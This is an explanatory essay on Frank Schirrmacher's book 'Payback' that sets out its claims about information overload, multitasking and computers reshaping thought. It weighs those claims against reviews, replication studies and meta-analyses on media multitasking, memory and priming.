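# Frank Schirrmacher's "Payback" (2009) on information overload and computers reshaping human thought

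## The book, its author and its claim in outline

*Payback* is a non-fiction book by the German journalist Frank Schirrmacher (1959–2014) about how computers, mobile phones and the internet affect their users' minds. Karl Blessing Verlag in Munich published it in November 2009, and it topped the German bestseller lists. The full title, in translation, is *Payback: Why the Information Age Forces Us to Do Things We Do Not Want to Do, and How We Win Back Control of Our Thinking*. Schirrmacher starts from the problem of information overload, in which more information reaches people than they have attention to process. He argues that overload wears down attention and memory and pushes people to adapt their thinking to the computer's logic, but he thinks they can recover.

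The book has two parts, which correspond to the two halves of its subtitle. The first, "Why we do what we do not want to do", has twenty chapters and runs to about 150 pages. The second, "How we can regain control over our thinking", has eight chapters and fewer than half as many pages, so most of the book is diagnosis. Chapter titles such as "Multitasking Is Bodily Harm", "The Transformation of the Human Being into Mathematics" and "Recipes for Carving Up and Preparing People" give a fair idea of the tone.

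### A maker of debates

Schirrmacher worked at the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), one of Germany's leading national dailies, from the age of 24. The political writer Albrecht von Lucke traces his career in *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher* (2014), published in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik. Schirrmacher became an editor in the feuilleton, the paper's arts and ideas section, in 1985, its head in 1989, and one of the paper's *Herausgeber* in 1994. Five people held this post at once, and the translation "publisher" is a little misleading. The literary agent John Brockman, who runs the online science and ideas magazine Edge, described the post there in *Frank Schirrmacher 1959-2014* (2014) as a mix of section head, co-editor-in-chief and chief executive.

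He used the post to start arguments that ran for months. In May 2000 he published a manifesto calling on Europe to stop supplying the world with melancholy and help write "the code for tomorrow". He then opened the feuilleton to what Brockman calls the "third culture", scientists who write for general readers about the basic questions of human existence. On 27 June 2000 the section's first six pages contained only letters from the human genome sequence. His 2004 book on Germany's ageing society, *Das Methusalem-Komplott*, sold more than a million copies there.

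Von Lucke credits Schirrmacher with making the FAZ feuilleton the forum for Germany's intellectual debates, but accuses him of a "jargon of the apocalypse" that was stronger in the books than in the articles. Von Lucke's example is the book on ageing, in which Schirrmacher predicted that the real shock would hit Germany between about 2010 and 2020, in a climate of sadness and fear. Writing in 2014, he found no relation between that vision and reality. He adds that the tabloid *Bild* and the news magazine *Der Spiegel* helped make the books bestsellers by printing extracts in advance. *Der Spiegel* did this for *Payback* too, introducing it with the question of who eats whom in the digital society.

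That record is a reason to discount how forcefully Schirrmacher makes a claim, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Von Lucke himself calls *Payback* perhaps Schirrmacher's most honest text and certainly his most personal. In his last book, *Ego*, Schirrmacher (2013) blamed game theory and Wall Street's algorithms for turning people into purely self-interested calculators. He died of a heart attack in June 2014, aged 54.

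### The opening confession

Schirrmacher opens the first chapter, "My Head Can't Keep Up Any More", by confessing that he can no longer meet the mental demands of the time. He manages his text messages, e-mails, feeds, news sites and phone calls like an air-traffic controller, always trying to prevent a collision and worried that he has missed the one thing that mattered. He also admits that he could not find a tradesman without Google.

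Schirrmacher stresses that he is no technophobe. He got a toy computer for his confirmation, knew Moore's law before he bought his first Amstrad, and says that computers never overtaxed him. The trouble, he says, arises where he and the machine meet. It feels to him as if his web browser were running on two platforms, one on his computer and a much slower one in his head. Programmers use "graceful degradation" to let a weak phone show a stripped-down version of an elaborate website, but he says his own brain undergoes a permanent degradation that is not graceful. He writes that he is "being eaten up": he is unfocused and forgetful, gives in to every distraction and, worst of all, can't tell whether what he knows is important or whether what he has forgotten was unimportant.

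Schirrmacher openly generalises from his own mind to those of many others. At this stage he supports the inference with anecdotes. The Stanford law professor Lawrence Lessig declared "e-mail bankruptcy" after eighty hours of failing to get through his inbox. A judge in New York wanted to dismiss a juror for googling the case, then learned that eight other jurors had done the same. The editor of an American literary magazine complained that his doctoral students could no longer read Faulkner, and admitted that he himself had stopped reading nineteenth-century novels.

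These are good stories, but they come from people who work mostly with messages and texts, and a newspaper publisher's inbox is hardly typical. Only one line in the passage sounds like a count of sufferers, and it was later changed. In the first edition, Schirrmacher quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett to the effect that "we" are probably the suffering majority. In the 2011 edition, the quotation reads "a silent majority" and no longer mentions suffering.

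### Informavores and three old ideologies

Eating is the book's central image. An informavore is an organism that consumes information. The American psychologist George A. Miller coined the word in 1983, reasoning that the mind survives by taking in information much as the body survives by taking in food, and Dennett later popularised it. Schirrmacher's German version, *Informationsfresser*, is built on the verb German normally uses for animals eating.

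Miller's term "informavore" is not alarming in itself, since it applies to all higher organisms. Schirrmacher makes it alarming by reversing the image. He writes that information eats attention. He borrows Dennett's remark that ideas are going through a population explosion and there are not enough brains to house them. He adds that Darwin realized there must be a struggle for survival after reading Malthus on populations that outgrow their food supply. In Schirrmacher's analogy, information is the population and attention is the food. He calls the resulting struggle, among pieces of information and among the people who need to get them first, digital Darwinism.

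In *The Age of the Informavore*, an interview with Brockman, Schirrmacher (2009) said both that we consume information and that information consumes us, which the critic Virginia Heffernan highlighted in her reply. The argument about overload depends on the second idea, because only that one involves a shortage.

Schirrmacher also frames his argument historically. He names the three theories that he thinks have had the most lasting effect on people's lives over the past two centuries, and he sees all of them returning as personal habits. Taylorism, which used the stopwatch to optimise factory work, returns as multitasking. Marxism returns as free information and as the small unpaid jobs that people do online, mainly to Google's profit. Darwinism returns as the advantage of whoever gets the decisive information first.

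He mainly gets the word "personalised" out of the comparison, and in the interview he explains it using Taylorism. A worker exhausted by the pace of a factory could blame somebody else and call the work inhuman, but people who can't cope with several streams of messages conclude that they are bad at multitasking and that it is, in his words, "my problem". The observation is shrewd and doesn't depend on any brain research.

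The Marxist part fits less well, because unpaid work that enriches a company is the kind of thing Marx attacked. In the interview Schirrmacher says "communism" instead, and his examples include newspapers and publishing houses that give their work away. He was describing his own industry's troubles and seems to have chosen the label afterward.

### The chain of claims

The opening chapter of "Payback" argues that the quantity of information grows while human attention does not. People respond by doing several things at once, which changes their memory, attention and mental abilities, and physically changes their brains. Schirrmacher compares the scale of this change only with what industrial work did to muscles and bodies. As people lose their sense of what is important, they leave the choice to algorithms, fixed procedures by which a computer sorts, ranks or predicts. Thinking then "literally"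 moves from the person to digital platforms. People come to feel that their lives follow a mathematical course they can no longer alter, and they submit to the machines in almost every field. Schirrmacher adds that all of this only prepares for a larger change, the awakening of a new kind of intelligence, an idea he takes from the historian of science George Dyson. He sees a way out if people allow themselves to be imperfect and strengthen the creativity, tolerance and presence of mind that computers lack.

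A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. Few people would dispute that information has multiplied. Experiments can test whether multitasking damages the mind, but the claim that people take on the computer's way of thinking is harder even to state in a testable form. Schirrmacher writes about all these steps with the same certainty. For instance, he calls the feeling of a mathematically fixed life one of the "documented" effects of information overload, but gives no note there to say who documented it.

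Even the first step of Schirrmacher's argument is shaky. To show how much information is growing, he cites an estimate from the University of California, Berkeley, that the world stored five exabytes of new information in 2003, which he equates with all the words human beings have ever spoken. The first edition adds that somebody must have produced and sent each of these items and somebody else must have read and stored it. That would be a crushing load on attention, but nobody ever sees most stored data, and the 2011 edition mentions only producing and storing. The correction is right, but it leaves the figure unconnected to overload, because the amount of data stored doesn't measure how much information reaches a person.

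Schirrmacher worries about competition among intelligent things, and he counts the hidden computer code that guides people's choices among the cleverest of them. He does not claim that the internet makes people stupid because it is full of rubbish. To find stupidity, he says, one need only look at commercial television. He cites the media scholar Clay Shirky's estimate that all of Wikipedia represents 98 million hours of human thought, about as many hours as Americans spend watching television advertising in one weekend.

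Schirrmacher added a preface to the 2011 edition to try to prevent some misreadings. He writes that the book is not against the new technologies and that there will never again be a life without them. He dismisses the cultural pessimism once directed at the railway and television as a thing of the past. He fears "the transformation of the human being into a computer", not computers as such, and he regards machines that set out on their own to control people as fantasy. He does not mind if a bank clerk uses an algorithm to judge whether a customer is creditworthy, but he objects when the clerk believes that the result is final. This position is calmer and easier to defend than the one in the first chapter, where people submit to the "authoritarian rule" of machines.

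### Reception

German newspapers reviewed the book widely, and opinions were divided. Uwe Justus Wenzel in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* found it instructive and balanced. The blogger Sascha Lobo complained in *Der Spiegel* that Schirrmacher had given a necessary debate a tone of rejection and resignation, and the psychologist Peter Kruse called him an onlooker to digital life.

Andrian Kreye's review in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which is sometimes presented as praise, both criticizes and compliments the book. Edge reprinted the opening of the review beside Schirrmacher's interview. The summary line under the headline says the book brings the digital debate up to date "aber nicht weiter" (but no further). Below it, Kreye writes that Schirrmacher is no digital outsider and meets thinkers such as Dyson as an equal.

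Kreye's later judgements were warmer. The obituary he wrote with two colleagues, excerpted by Edge, called *Payback* the first intellectual engagement with digital culture to appear in Germany. That is too generous, since the educationist Hartmut von Hentig had published a long critique of computers and the internet in 2002. In *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, Kreye (2018) made the more modest claim that Schirrmacher was one of the first intellectuals to address how technology transforms society.

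The best-known discussion of these ideas in English took place before the book was published. In July 2009 Schirrmacher had e-mailed Brockman from Vietnam with questions for Dyson and other American thinkers. Brockman interviewed him in English in his Frankfurt office that October and published the conversation, mostly verbatim, on 27 October. Sixteen people replied, including Brockman. They were responding to a loose conversation rather than a book with notes. Schirrmacher was also drawing on the work of several of them, including Dyson and the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and John Bargh, so their interest is not independent confirmation of his ideas.

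Some were sympathetic. The American writer Nicholas Carr, who was making a similar case at the time, agreed that brains were adapting to the net. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, thought the interview captured many people's feeling that they no longer knew where their thoughts came from. He added that using computers a lot had not made his grandchildren very different. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, shared the worry but asked Schirrmacher to drop the tone of inevitability.

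The computer scientist David Gelernter rejected Schirrmacher's argument. He wrote that the observation that people depend on gadgets to remember things applied to the invention of writing, and he asked when people had ever not forgotten things. The psychologist Steven Pinker did not criticize Schirrmacher himself but placed much of the wider discussion in a line of panics going back to the telegraph and the postcard. He proposed asking whether the new media served truth and sound argument better or worse than the old, while scrutinizing the old media too.

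The most direct challenge came from Annalena McAfee, a former literary editor at the *Guardian*, who wanted "some good empirical evidence" before drawing a conclusion. She said she would be persuaded by a rise in attention disorders demonstrably linked to computer use, studies showing more memory loss among the young, and brain scans comparing people who multitask with people who do one thing at a time.

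## How information overload and multitasking are said to weaken attention and memory

*Payback* starts from the premise that attention is scarce. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention, and hardly anybody disputes this. Schirrmacher adds, by analogy with Malthus and Darwin, that pieces of information must compete for this limited attention.

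### Digital Darwinism and the Matthew effect

The educationist Otto Peters (2013) summarises the book's later chapters in *Against the Tide*, and the page numbers below are his unless they fall in the opening chapter. In the chapter on digital Darwinism, Schirrmacher rewrites "survival of the fittest" as survival of the best-informed. News consumers, bankers, politicians and Facebook members all gain by knowing things sooner than others (p. 121). The pieces of information that attract the most requests and links win, regardless of their quality, and Google strengthens this tendency because its ranking counts links. Schirrmacher calls this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which whoever has will receive more, and considers it the "genotype" of the internet and all digital technologies (p. 123).

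In an invented example, two equally good pages on the same subject start with 6 links and 5 links. A search engine that ranks by links puts the first page on top, so 900 of the next 1,000 readers see that page and 100 see the other. One reader in ten adds a link to the page they have seen, which brings the counts to 96 and 15. If the readers had split evenly, the counts would have been 56 and 55. The first page's lead has grown from 1 link to 81, even though the pages are equally good. The second page has tripled its links, but its share of the total has fallen from 45 per cent to 14.

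The example assumes that readers link to whatever they happen to see. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how far people behave like this in a 2006 experiment, in which about 14,000 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people into eight separate "worlds", each with its own counts. Seeing the counts made the hits bigger, and different songs became hits in different worlds. But the songs that listeners preferred when they saw no counts rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well. This suggests that prominence does reinforce itself, but that "regardless of quality" overstates the effect.

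Annalena McAfee doubted that information overload was new. In her reply to the interview with Schirrmacher, she wrote that libraries had always held more than one brain could handle, and that the internet had no shortage of shelf space. Her first point is fair, but the second doesn't address Schirrmacher's concern, which is that readers' time is scarce.

### The user on alert

The competition is a problem for the mind as well as for publishers, because nobody knows in advance which message will matter and the only safe policy is to check them all. Schirrmacher says that he goes into a state of false alarm several times a day (p. 15). He jokes that he will soon be an honorary member of a growing group of Japanese commuters who miss their underground stop and then can't remember its name. He also describes memory as the greatest enemy of new information (p. 19), presumably because attention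 spent on what one already knows isn't available for new items.

In the interview, Schirrmacher explains why a person in this state loses the sense of what matters. He says that deciding what is important is "something very linear" and takes time. When everything arrives at once, a message about an uprising in Iran competes with one about Ashton Kutcher, and another comes in before the person has weighed the two. On this account, someone with a good memory can still judge badly because they have no time to decide what is important.

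Nick Bilton, then an editor at the *New York Times*, thought this was an older generation's problem. He replied that people "born connected" feel no need to consume everything. They let their community filter the flow and pass on what is good, and what is important to one person need not be important to another. Bilton attributed other people's unease to a fear of missing something, which is close to Schirrmacher's diagnosis. Bilton's remedy is less convincing, because a community passing on what its members already liked produced the runaway hits in the music experiment. Relying on a community may calm the user, but it doesn't stop items that are already prominent from getting the most attention.

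Peter Kruse made the objection more personal by remarking that Schirrmacher was only an onlooker. According to Peters, Kruse also diagnosed "stranger anxiety". That may well be accurate, but Schirrmacher could still be right as an outsider. Researchers can test his claims by measuring whether people who are at home in the digital world suffer the same effects.

### Why "bodily harm"

Schirrmacher calls multitasking the "twin sister" of the new simultaneity of information (p. 16). His chapter on it is titled "Multitasking ist Körperverletzung" ("Multitasking is bodily harm"), which uses the name of a criminal offence in German law. He argues that a computer can carry out several tasks at once without effort, whereas humans are "linear beings" (p. 69), and that people who try to keep up suffer headaches, blackouts and nervousness (p. 50). He calls multitasking an ideology, a digital Taylorism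 "with a sadistic drive structure".

The comparison with computers is a little unfair to people, because a single processor also multitasks by switching rapidly between jobs. Its advantage is that it stores its exact place in each job and resumes there, while a person who turns from a report to an e-mail has to work out where they left off when they return.

For the economic side, Schirrmacher relies on the Harvard economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who he says concluded in 2008 that the compulsion to keep turning to other problems sets off an "economic spiral of failure" (p. 70). The phrase fits a short theoretical paper that Mullainathan published that year with Abhijit Banerjee. In their model, poor people have more worries at home that distract them from work, so they earn less and can't afford the things that would relieve those worries. Poverty drives this spiral, so applying it to well-paid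 people with too many e-mails takes an extra argument.

Schirrmacher uses brain chemistry to explain why people keep doing something so harmful. He argues that humans have an archaic craving for news, which search engines satisfy better than any earlier medium. When a user finds an urgently needed piece of information, he says, the brain releases dopamine, and the user seeks the same experience repeatedly until it becomes an addiction (p. 137). Peters's summary calls dopamine "the pleasure substance", a description that neuroscientists had largely given up by 2009. They link dopamine more closely to wanting a reward, and to getting a better reward than expected, than to enjoying one. This would suit Schirrmacher's case, since people often check their phones without much pleasure. But dopamine also plays a part in eating and winning at cards, so its release can't show that a habit is an addiction.

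John Bargh objected that people are born multitaskers. The brain discards most of its sensory input within half a second and manages many processes at once without our noticing. Only conscious multitasking, such as talking on the phone while driving, is hard, and practice helps even there, because a skill that has become automatic no longer needs conscious attention. A basketball star, for example, can plan a route through the defence while dribbling.

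The objection corrects the sweeping remark about linear beings but doesn't refute most of the chapter, since reading messages while writing a report is conscious work. Dribbling becomes automatic because the movement stays much the same, while each message has new content. But if Bargh's remark about practice applies to media, people who juggle them all day should be better at it than people who don't.

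### The Stanford study

Three Stanford researchers had just tested this, and Schirrmacher calls their result "sensational" (p. 71). It is his main evidence. Ophir, Nass and Wagner (2009), in *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, began with an online questionnaire that 262 students completed. The students estimated how many hours they spent on each of a dozen media, from print to instant messaging. For each one they also said how often they used the others at the same time. The answers ran from "never", which counted as 0, to "most of the time", which counted as 1. The researchers then calculated a media multitasking index:

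MMI = Σ (mᵢ × hᵢ) / h_total

Here mᵢ is the sum of a student's answers for medium i, hᵢ the hours spent on that medium, and h_total the hours spent on all media. The index is roughly the average number of other media that accompany an hour of media use. A student who surfs the web with music on most of the time, and with phone calls, e-mail, chat and texting some of the time, scores 1 + 4 × 0.67 = 3.68 for web surfing.

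The average score was 4.38, with a standard deviation of 1.52, and the scores formed a smooth curve with no separate cluster of multitaskers. The researchers invited students whose scores were at least one standard deviation above or below the average. In the first task they compared 19 heavy multitaskers with 22 light ones, and in the other tasks they compared 15 with 15.

In the filter task, participants briefly saw a pattern of red and blue bars, then saw it again and had to say whether a red bar had turned. Extra blue bars impaired the heavy multitaskers but not the light ones. With two red bars and six blue ones, the heavy group held about 1.4 red bars in memory and the light group about 1.7. In a second task, participants watched a stream of letters for a red X that followed a red A. The heavy group responded more slowly only when irrelevant letters came between the two. In a third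 task, participants judged whether each letter matched the one two or three places earlier. The heavy group gave more false alarms when comparing letters three places apart, about 4.8 per cent against 3.2. Finally, participants sorted either a number as odd or even or a letter as vowel or consonant, depending on a cue. The heavy group was slower throughout and lost more time when the task changed.

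Practice did not seem to have helped, contrary to what Bargh's remark would suggest. The researchers concluded that heavy multitaskers are more open to interference from what is in front of them and from what they still have in mind. The groups did not differ in how much they could remember when there was nothing to ignore, or in how well they could stop a response they had already begun.

Schirrmacher draws much broader conclusions from these tests. According to Peters, he describes multitaskers as muddle-headed people who cannot tell the important from the unimportant, think more and more faultily, give in easily to manipulation and temptation, and are increasingly ready to let machines think for them. The tests involved coloured bars and single letters. The experimenters told participants which items were important, so nobody had to work that out, and no task measured temptation or trust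 in machines. Showing that people's thinking grows more and more faulty would also require testing the same people repeatedly over time.

The comparison also cannot show that multitasking weakened the filter, because the researchers compared existing groups and did not assign anyone to multitask. People with a weak filter may instead be drawn to juggling media, or something else, such as boredom or lack of sleep, could cause both.

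In September 2010, the linguist Mark Liberman added a fourth possibility in a Language Log post titled *Are "heavy media multitaskers" really heavy media multitaskers?* The index relies on students' own estimates, and easily distracted people may report more distractions because they notice them more. Liberman compared this to how he had suddenly become aware of all the stairs on his campus after tearing ligaments in his knee. An earlier comparison of survey answers with diaries had found correlations of only 0.20 to 0.58, depending on the medium. The heavy group's results also varied more, so a few very distractible students could have produced much of the difference. One reader pointed out that the questionnaire would count people as multitaskers if they wore headphones to shut out distractions, as many do.

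Clifford Nass, one of the paper's authors, replied under the post that the concerns were valid and that the paper made no claims about cause and effect "because they cannot be supported by the data". Public statements about the study had been less careful and closer to Schirrmacher's reading. Stanford Report (2009), the university's news service, wrote that even trying to multitask "may impair your cognitive control". In the Associated Press story *Folks who multitask the most aren't so good at it, study says*, Schmid (2009) quotes Nass as saying, "The more media people use, the worse they are at using any media."

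### What happened when others repeated it

Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein (2017) used the Stanford programs to run the four tasks twice, once with 23 students in Indonesia and once with 30 in the Netherlands. Their paper, *Cognitive control in media multitaskers*, reuses the original title. They looked for the seven differences that the Stanford conclusion was based on. The table gives the size of each as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A positive number means that heavy multitaskers did worse, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result in a replication.

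| Difference | Stanford | Indonesia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter task, effect of extra blue bars | 0.68 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| Red letters, speed when X follows A | 1.19 | 0.32 | 1.26* |
| Red letters, speed when X follows another letter | 1.19 | 0.79* | 0.48 |
| Letter matching, extra false alarms at three places | 0.84 | 0.13 | under 0.01 |
| Numbers and letters, speed after a change of task | 0.97 | 0.84* | 0.66* |
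| Numbers and letters, speed without a change | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Numbers and letters, time lost by changing | 0.96 | 1.35* | 0.46 |

Five of the fourteen tests were significant, when about eleven would be expected if the original effects were as large as reported. Nearly all the differences point the same way, but this is weaker support for a smaller effect than it looks, because the same few people did all the tasks in each country, and one unusually distractible group could shift all of its country's results. The samples were also small, as they were in the original studies.

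In the same paper's more informative meta-analysis, Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein combined 39 results from different studies and found a small but statistically significant average difference of 0.17. However, the small studies showed suspiciously large effects, and small studies with null or opposite results seemed to be missing, perhaps because nobody had published them. Two different corrections for this reduced the average to 0.07 and 0.001, neither distinguishable from zero. A new study would need 428 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even the uncorrected effect. The index itself may partly explain the weak results, because someone who combines laptop and television for one hour a day can get the same score as someone who does so for sixteen.

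Anthony Wagner, one of the original three researchers, still saw a pattern in a decade of research that he reviewed with the neuroscientist Melina Uncapher. In Stanford Report (2018), he said that heavy multitaskers did significantly worse on simple memory tasks, but he considered it too early to judge the impact. Douglas Parry and Daniel le Roux published a further meta-analysis in 2021. *Investigating the relationship between media multitasking and executive function*, a 2025 study of a military population, cites it for a small negative link between media multitasking and working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds. The 2025 study also cites Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein in support, but their estimate is weak evidence for this link because it covered distractibility of every kind and disappeared after correction. The study describes results on the letter-matching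 task as mixed.

Abrahamse, Parry, le Roux and colleagues (2026), in their review *Media-Multitasking and Attentional Control*, separate two questions that Schirrmacher runs together. Researchers broadly agree that people do worse at their main task while multitasking, but after nearly two decades they have not resolved whether the habit has lasting effects. Studies of task switching, for instance, have variously found that heavy multitaskers do worse, better or no differently. The reviewers suspect that the usual tests are part of the problem, because they treat attention as a fixed capacity and measure it once. People filter out distractions better and switch faster when they expect a reward, so a poor score may reflect low motivation rather than an inability to concentrate.

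Most of this research still compares people at a single point in time. One exception is a study by Susanne Baumgartner and colleagues, which followed Dutch adolescents over time and reported in 2018 that media multitasking predicted later attention problems only in the younger ones. If multitasking does lasting harm, studies of children may be more likely to find it than studies of the tired professionals Schirrmacher describes.

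McAfee's demand for evidence has therefore been partly met. *Media use, attention, mental health and academic performance*, a 2021 paper on children aged 8 to 12, lists studies that link media multitasking with higher scores on attention deficit disorder questionnaires, differences in a brain network for attention, and poorer memory retrieval due to lapses of attention. These findings match the items on her list fairly closely, but they are correlations, and she had asked for proof of a link with growing computer use.

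The same research bears on Bilton and Kruse's idea that only outsiders have a problem. The Stanford participants were students who had grown up with computers, and the heaviest users among them did worse. This counts against the idea, but only to the extent that the finding holds up. Wiradhany and Nieuwenstein found no significant difference between studies of adolescents, students and the general population. None of this research measures how uneasy people feel, and Bilton and Kruse may be right about that.

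### Search engines and forgetting

Distraction can make people forget things. People may also not form a memory in the first place because a machine will keep the information. Schirrmacher thought gadgets were having this effect, and David Gelernter objected that people had always forgotten things.

The best-known evidence appeared in 2011, two years after the book, when Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported four experiments in *Science*. In the first, participants answered trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words like "Google" than of other brand names. The researchers took this as a sign that participants were already thinking of looking up the answers. In another experiment, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements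 recalled fewer of them later than those who believed it would erase them. In the last, participants remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

The colour-naming result was one of eight that failed to replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples in 2018. The saving effect has better support. Joshua Schooler and Benjamin Storm found in 2021 that people remember saved information less well, but only if they have reason to trust that the computer saved it.

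This looks more like a sensible division of labour than a failing memory. In 2015 Storm and Sean Stone found that people who saved one list of words before studying a second remembered the second better. A reliable notebook could have the same effect, so the mechanism is not specific to computers. Gelernter's objection still stands after these experiments, because showing that people now forget more than they used to would require comparing them with people from before the internet.

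## How people are said to adopt the computer's way of thinking, and Nicholas Carr's version of the claim

In Schirrmacher's account, people who can't keep up with the computer try to become more like it. Peters quotes him as saying that multitasking is an attempt by humans to turn into computers, and that the attempt is bound to fail (p. 73). Schirrmacher's claim covers working at the computer's pace, describing oneself in its terms and leaving one's decisions to it, and the evidence for each is different.

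### Digital Taylorism

His model for the first is the factory. In the early 1880s the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor took a stopwatch into the Midvale Steel plant in Philadelphia. According to Carr's *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008), Taylor timed every movement of a group of machinists, broke each job into small steps and tried different ways of doing each step. He then wrote exact instructions for the "one best method". The workers complained that he had made them into little more than automatons, but the plant's output rose sharply.

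Schirrmacher took the phrase "digital Taylorism" from the American journalist Maggie Jackson, who argues that the computer, like Taylorism, works in small units and divides people's lives, time and thoughts to match. Taylor fitted the body to the machine, and Schirrmacher thinks that people are now fitting their brains to the computer (pp. 49–50). In the interview, he traces this back to a late nineteenth-century debate, especially in Germany and Austria, about the "human motor" and adapting muscles to the new machines. He says that the term "calories" dates from this effort to optimise the workforce, but the calorie is several decades older. Physiologists of the period did use it to work out how much food a labourer's effort required.

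One weakness of the analogy is that Taylor wanted each worker to do one small task without wasted movement, while somebody who breaks off a report to answer three messages does the opposite. The comparison fits call centres and warehouses better, where software scripts and times the work, but there the employer still controls the pace and the workers know who is responsible.

Schirrmacher noticed that overloaded users blame themselves, but in Carr's account they have a manager, Google. He says it runs thousands of experiments a day on its users' behaviour and uses the results to refine its algorithms. Google and other internet companies collect more data and show more advertisements when people click faster, so they profit from distraction. If Carr is right, users who think they are simply bad at multitasking have overlooked this commercial interest.

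### How a tool changes its user

Schirrmacher writes that as computers spread from the military to banks, then to universities and doctors' practices, they changed the people who worked with them everywhere (p. 23). He relies for the theory on Gerd Gigerenzer, who set out the history in his reply to the interview.

In the 1790s the French government wanted new logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the decimal system. The engineer Gaspard de Prony, inspired by Adam Smith's praise of the division of labour, organised the work as a hierarchy. A handful of first-rate mathematicians devised the formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis worked under them, and 70 or 80 unskilled people did millions of additions and subtractions.

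A table of squares shows how hard mathematics can become simple addition. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 1, 3, 5 and 7, and these differences always grow by 2. Someone who has never heard of squaring can therefore find the next square by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25. Once Prony had shown that people could do such work while understanding almost nothing of the whole, the English mathematician Charles Babbage could imagine a machine doing it instead. He named parts of his mechanical computer "mill" and "store" after the textile industry and borrowed the idea of punched cards from the Jacquard loom.

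Computers were first modelled on a workforce, and in the 1950s psychologists began to model the mind on the computer. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell proposed that human thought was a hierarchy of subroutines, stores and intermediate goals that splits a hard problem into simple ones. They tried out their first program, the Logic Theorist, without a computer. Simon gathered his wife, children and graduate students in a room, and each of them acted as one subroutine.

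Schirrmacher concludes that a tool can change the person who uses it. Gigerenzer's history mostly shows the narrower point that a tool changed scientists' *theories* of thinking. People also compared the brain to clockwork, and nobody supposes that this made their brains work like clocks. The history poses another problem for Schirrmacher, because Prony's workers calculated like a computer before anyone had built one, as a result of how Prony had organised their work.

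Gigerenzer himself drew a milder conclusion. He thinks technology and mentality adapt to each other, bringing both losses and gains. Writing made memorising less important but made it possible to compare texts and do higher arithmetic. He reports that his bank accountant could not work out 20 per cent of 500 euros without a calculator, but he presents this as an example an imagined technophobe would give.

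Schirrmacher also credits Gigerenzer with the idea that thinking leaves the brain and continues on a platform outside the body. David Gelernter rejected this, replying that complex things happen outside the body, but they aren't thinking unless they're conscious. A thunderstorm is complex and highly organised, but nobody says the atmosphere is thinking. This is a good reply to the claim in *Payback* that thinking "literally" moves to digital platforms. It doesn't answer Schirrmacher's more practical worry about who decides what is important, since an unconscious ranking program can determine which of a thousand articles someone reads.

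### Calculable people

Schirrmacher's argument about prediction has aged best. He writes that every search and click feeds a database, and he adds in the 2011 preface that a networked computer records even how long people hesitate before following a link. Software compares these traces with those of millions of others, and the comparison shows that people are more alike than they suppose. He says that more people than one would think buy a bathrobe on Wednesdays at ten, enjoy Hermann Hesse, take an interest in organic food and use Facebook at two in the morning. A company that knows three of these habits can make a good guess at the fourth.

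Schirrmacher then claims that users adopt the companies' view of them. They begin to call up their achievements, feelings and the whole course of their lives as if these were information (p. 88), and they judge their lives by quantities of processed data (p. 193). Someone who checks a wristband to find out how well they slept does roughly this. Schirrmacher calls the end point the transformation of the human being into mathematics (p. 99).

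Schirrmacher also sees a shift of power. He writes in the preface that people who demonstrably decided against a computer's recommendation are already at a legal disadvantage, and he mentions doctors and investment bankers. He cites no case there, but the mechanism is plausible. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation can point to the software, while one who wrongly overrules it has to explain why. That would lead doctors to defer to the computer even if it had not changed their brains.

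Later research partly supports the claim that companies will soon know more about people than people know about themselves. Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported in 2015 that a computer model could judge Facebook users' personalities from their "likes" more accurately than their friends could. The computer's judgments had a correlation of 0.56 with the users' own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments. Because the study measured accuracy against the users' own answers, this comparison can't show that the computer knew them better than they knew themselves.

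In the interview, Schirrmacher connected prediction with free will. Apple's iTunes "Genius" already predicted which songs people would like, and he expected Google to determine whether a concert was good before the listener did. Annalena McAfee replied that a good bookseller had always done the same, with more mistakes, and that she would happily give up her free will for such a service. Steven Pinker observed that free will can mean a decision-making system that pursues goals and responds to knowledge, without requiring an immaterial soul. People plainly have such a system. On that view, you still choose freely when a friend correctly predicts what you will order.

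Schirrmacher could answer that the danger is people *believing* they have no free will. Some early experiments suggested that this belief made people cheat more. In 2023, Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined well over a hundred experiments. They found that researchers can slightly weaken people's belief in free will, but they found no convincing evidence that this changes behaviour.

John Bargh expressed the most alarming version of Schirrmacher's worry. He wrote that psychologists were rapidly building an atlas of unconscious influences, and he feared that artificial agents would search it and steer people in real time. His confidence came from priming, the claimed influence of unnoticed cues on later thought and behaviour. In Bargh's best-known experiment, published in 1996, students who had worked with words associated with old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen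 and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with 120 participants, using infrared sensors to time them, and found no such effect. In a second experiment, the primed participants slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to.

Daniel Kahneman wrote in his reply to Schirrmacher that "we are bathing in primes". In 2012 he warned priming researchers of a looming "train wreck", and he later admitted that he had trusted studies that were too small. But when Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 experiments that used words as primes in 2016, they still found an average effect on behaviour of about a third of a standard deviation. Nobody could build Bargh's atlas from effects this modest and unreliable, but companies don't need it, because they can predict what people will do from their past behaviour.

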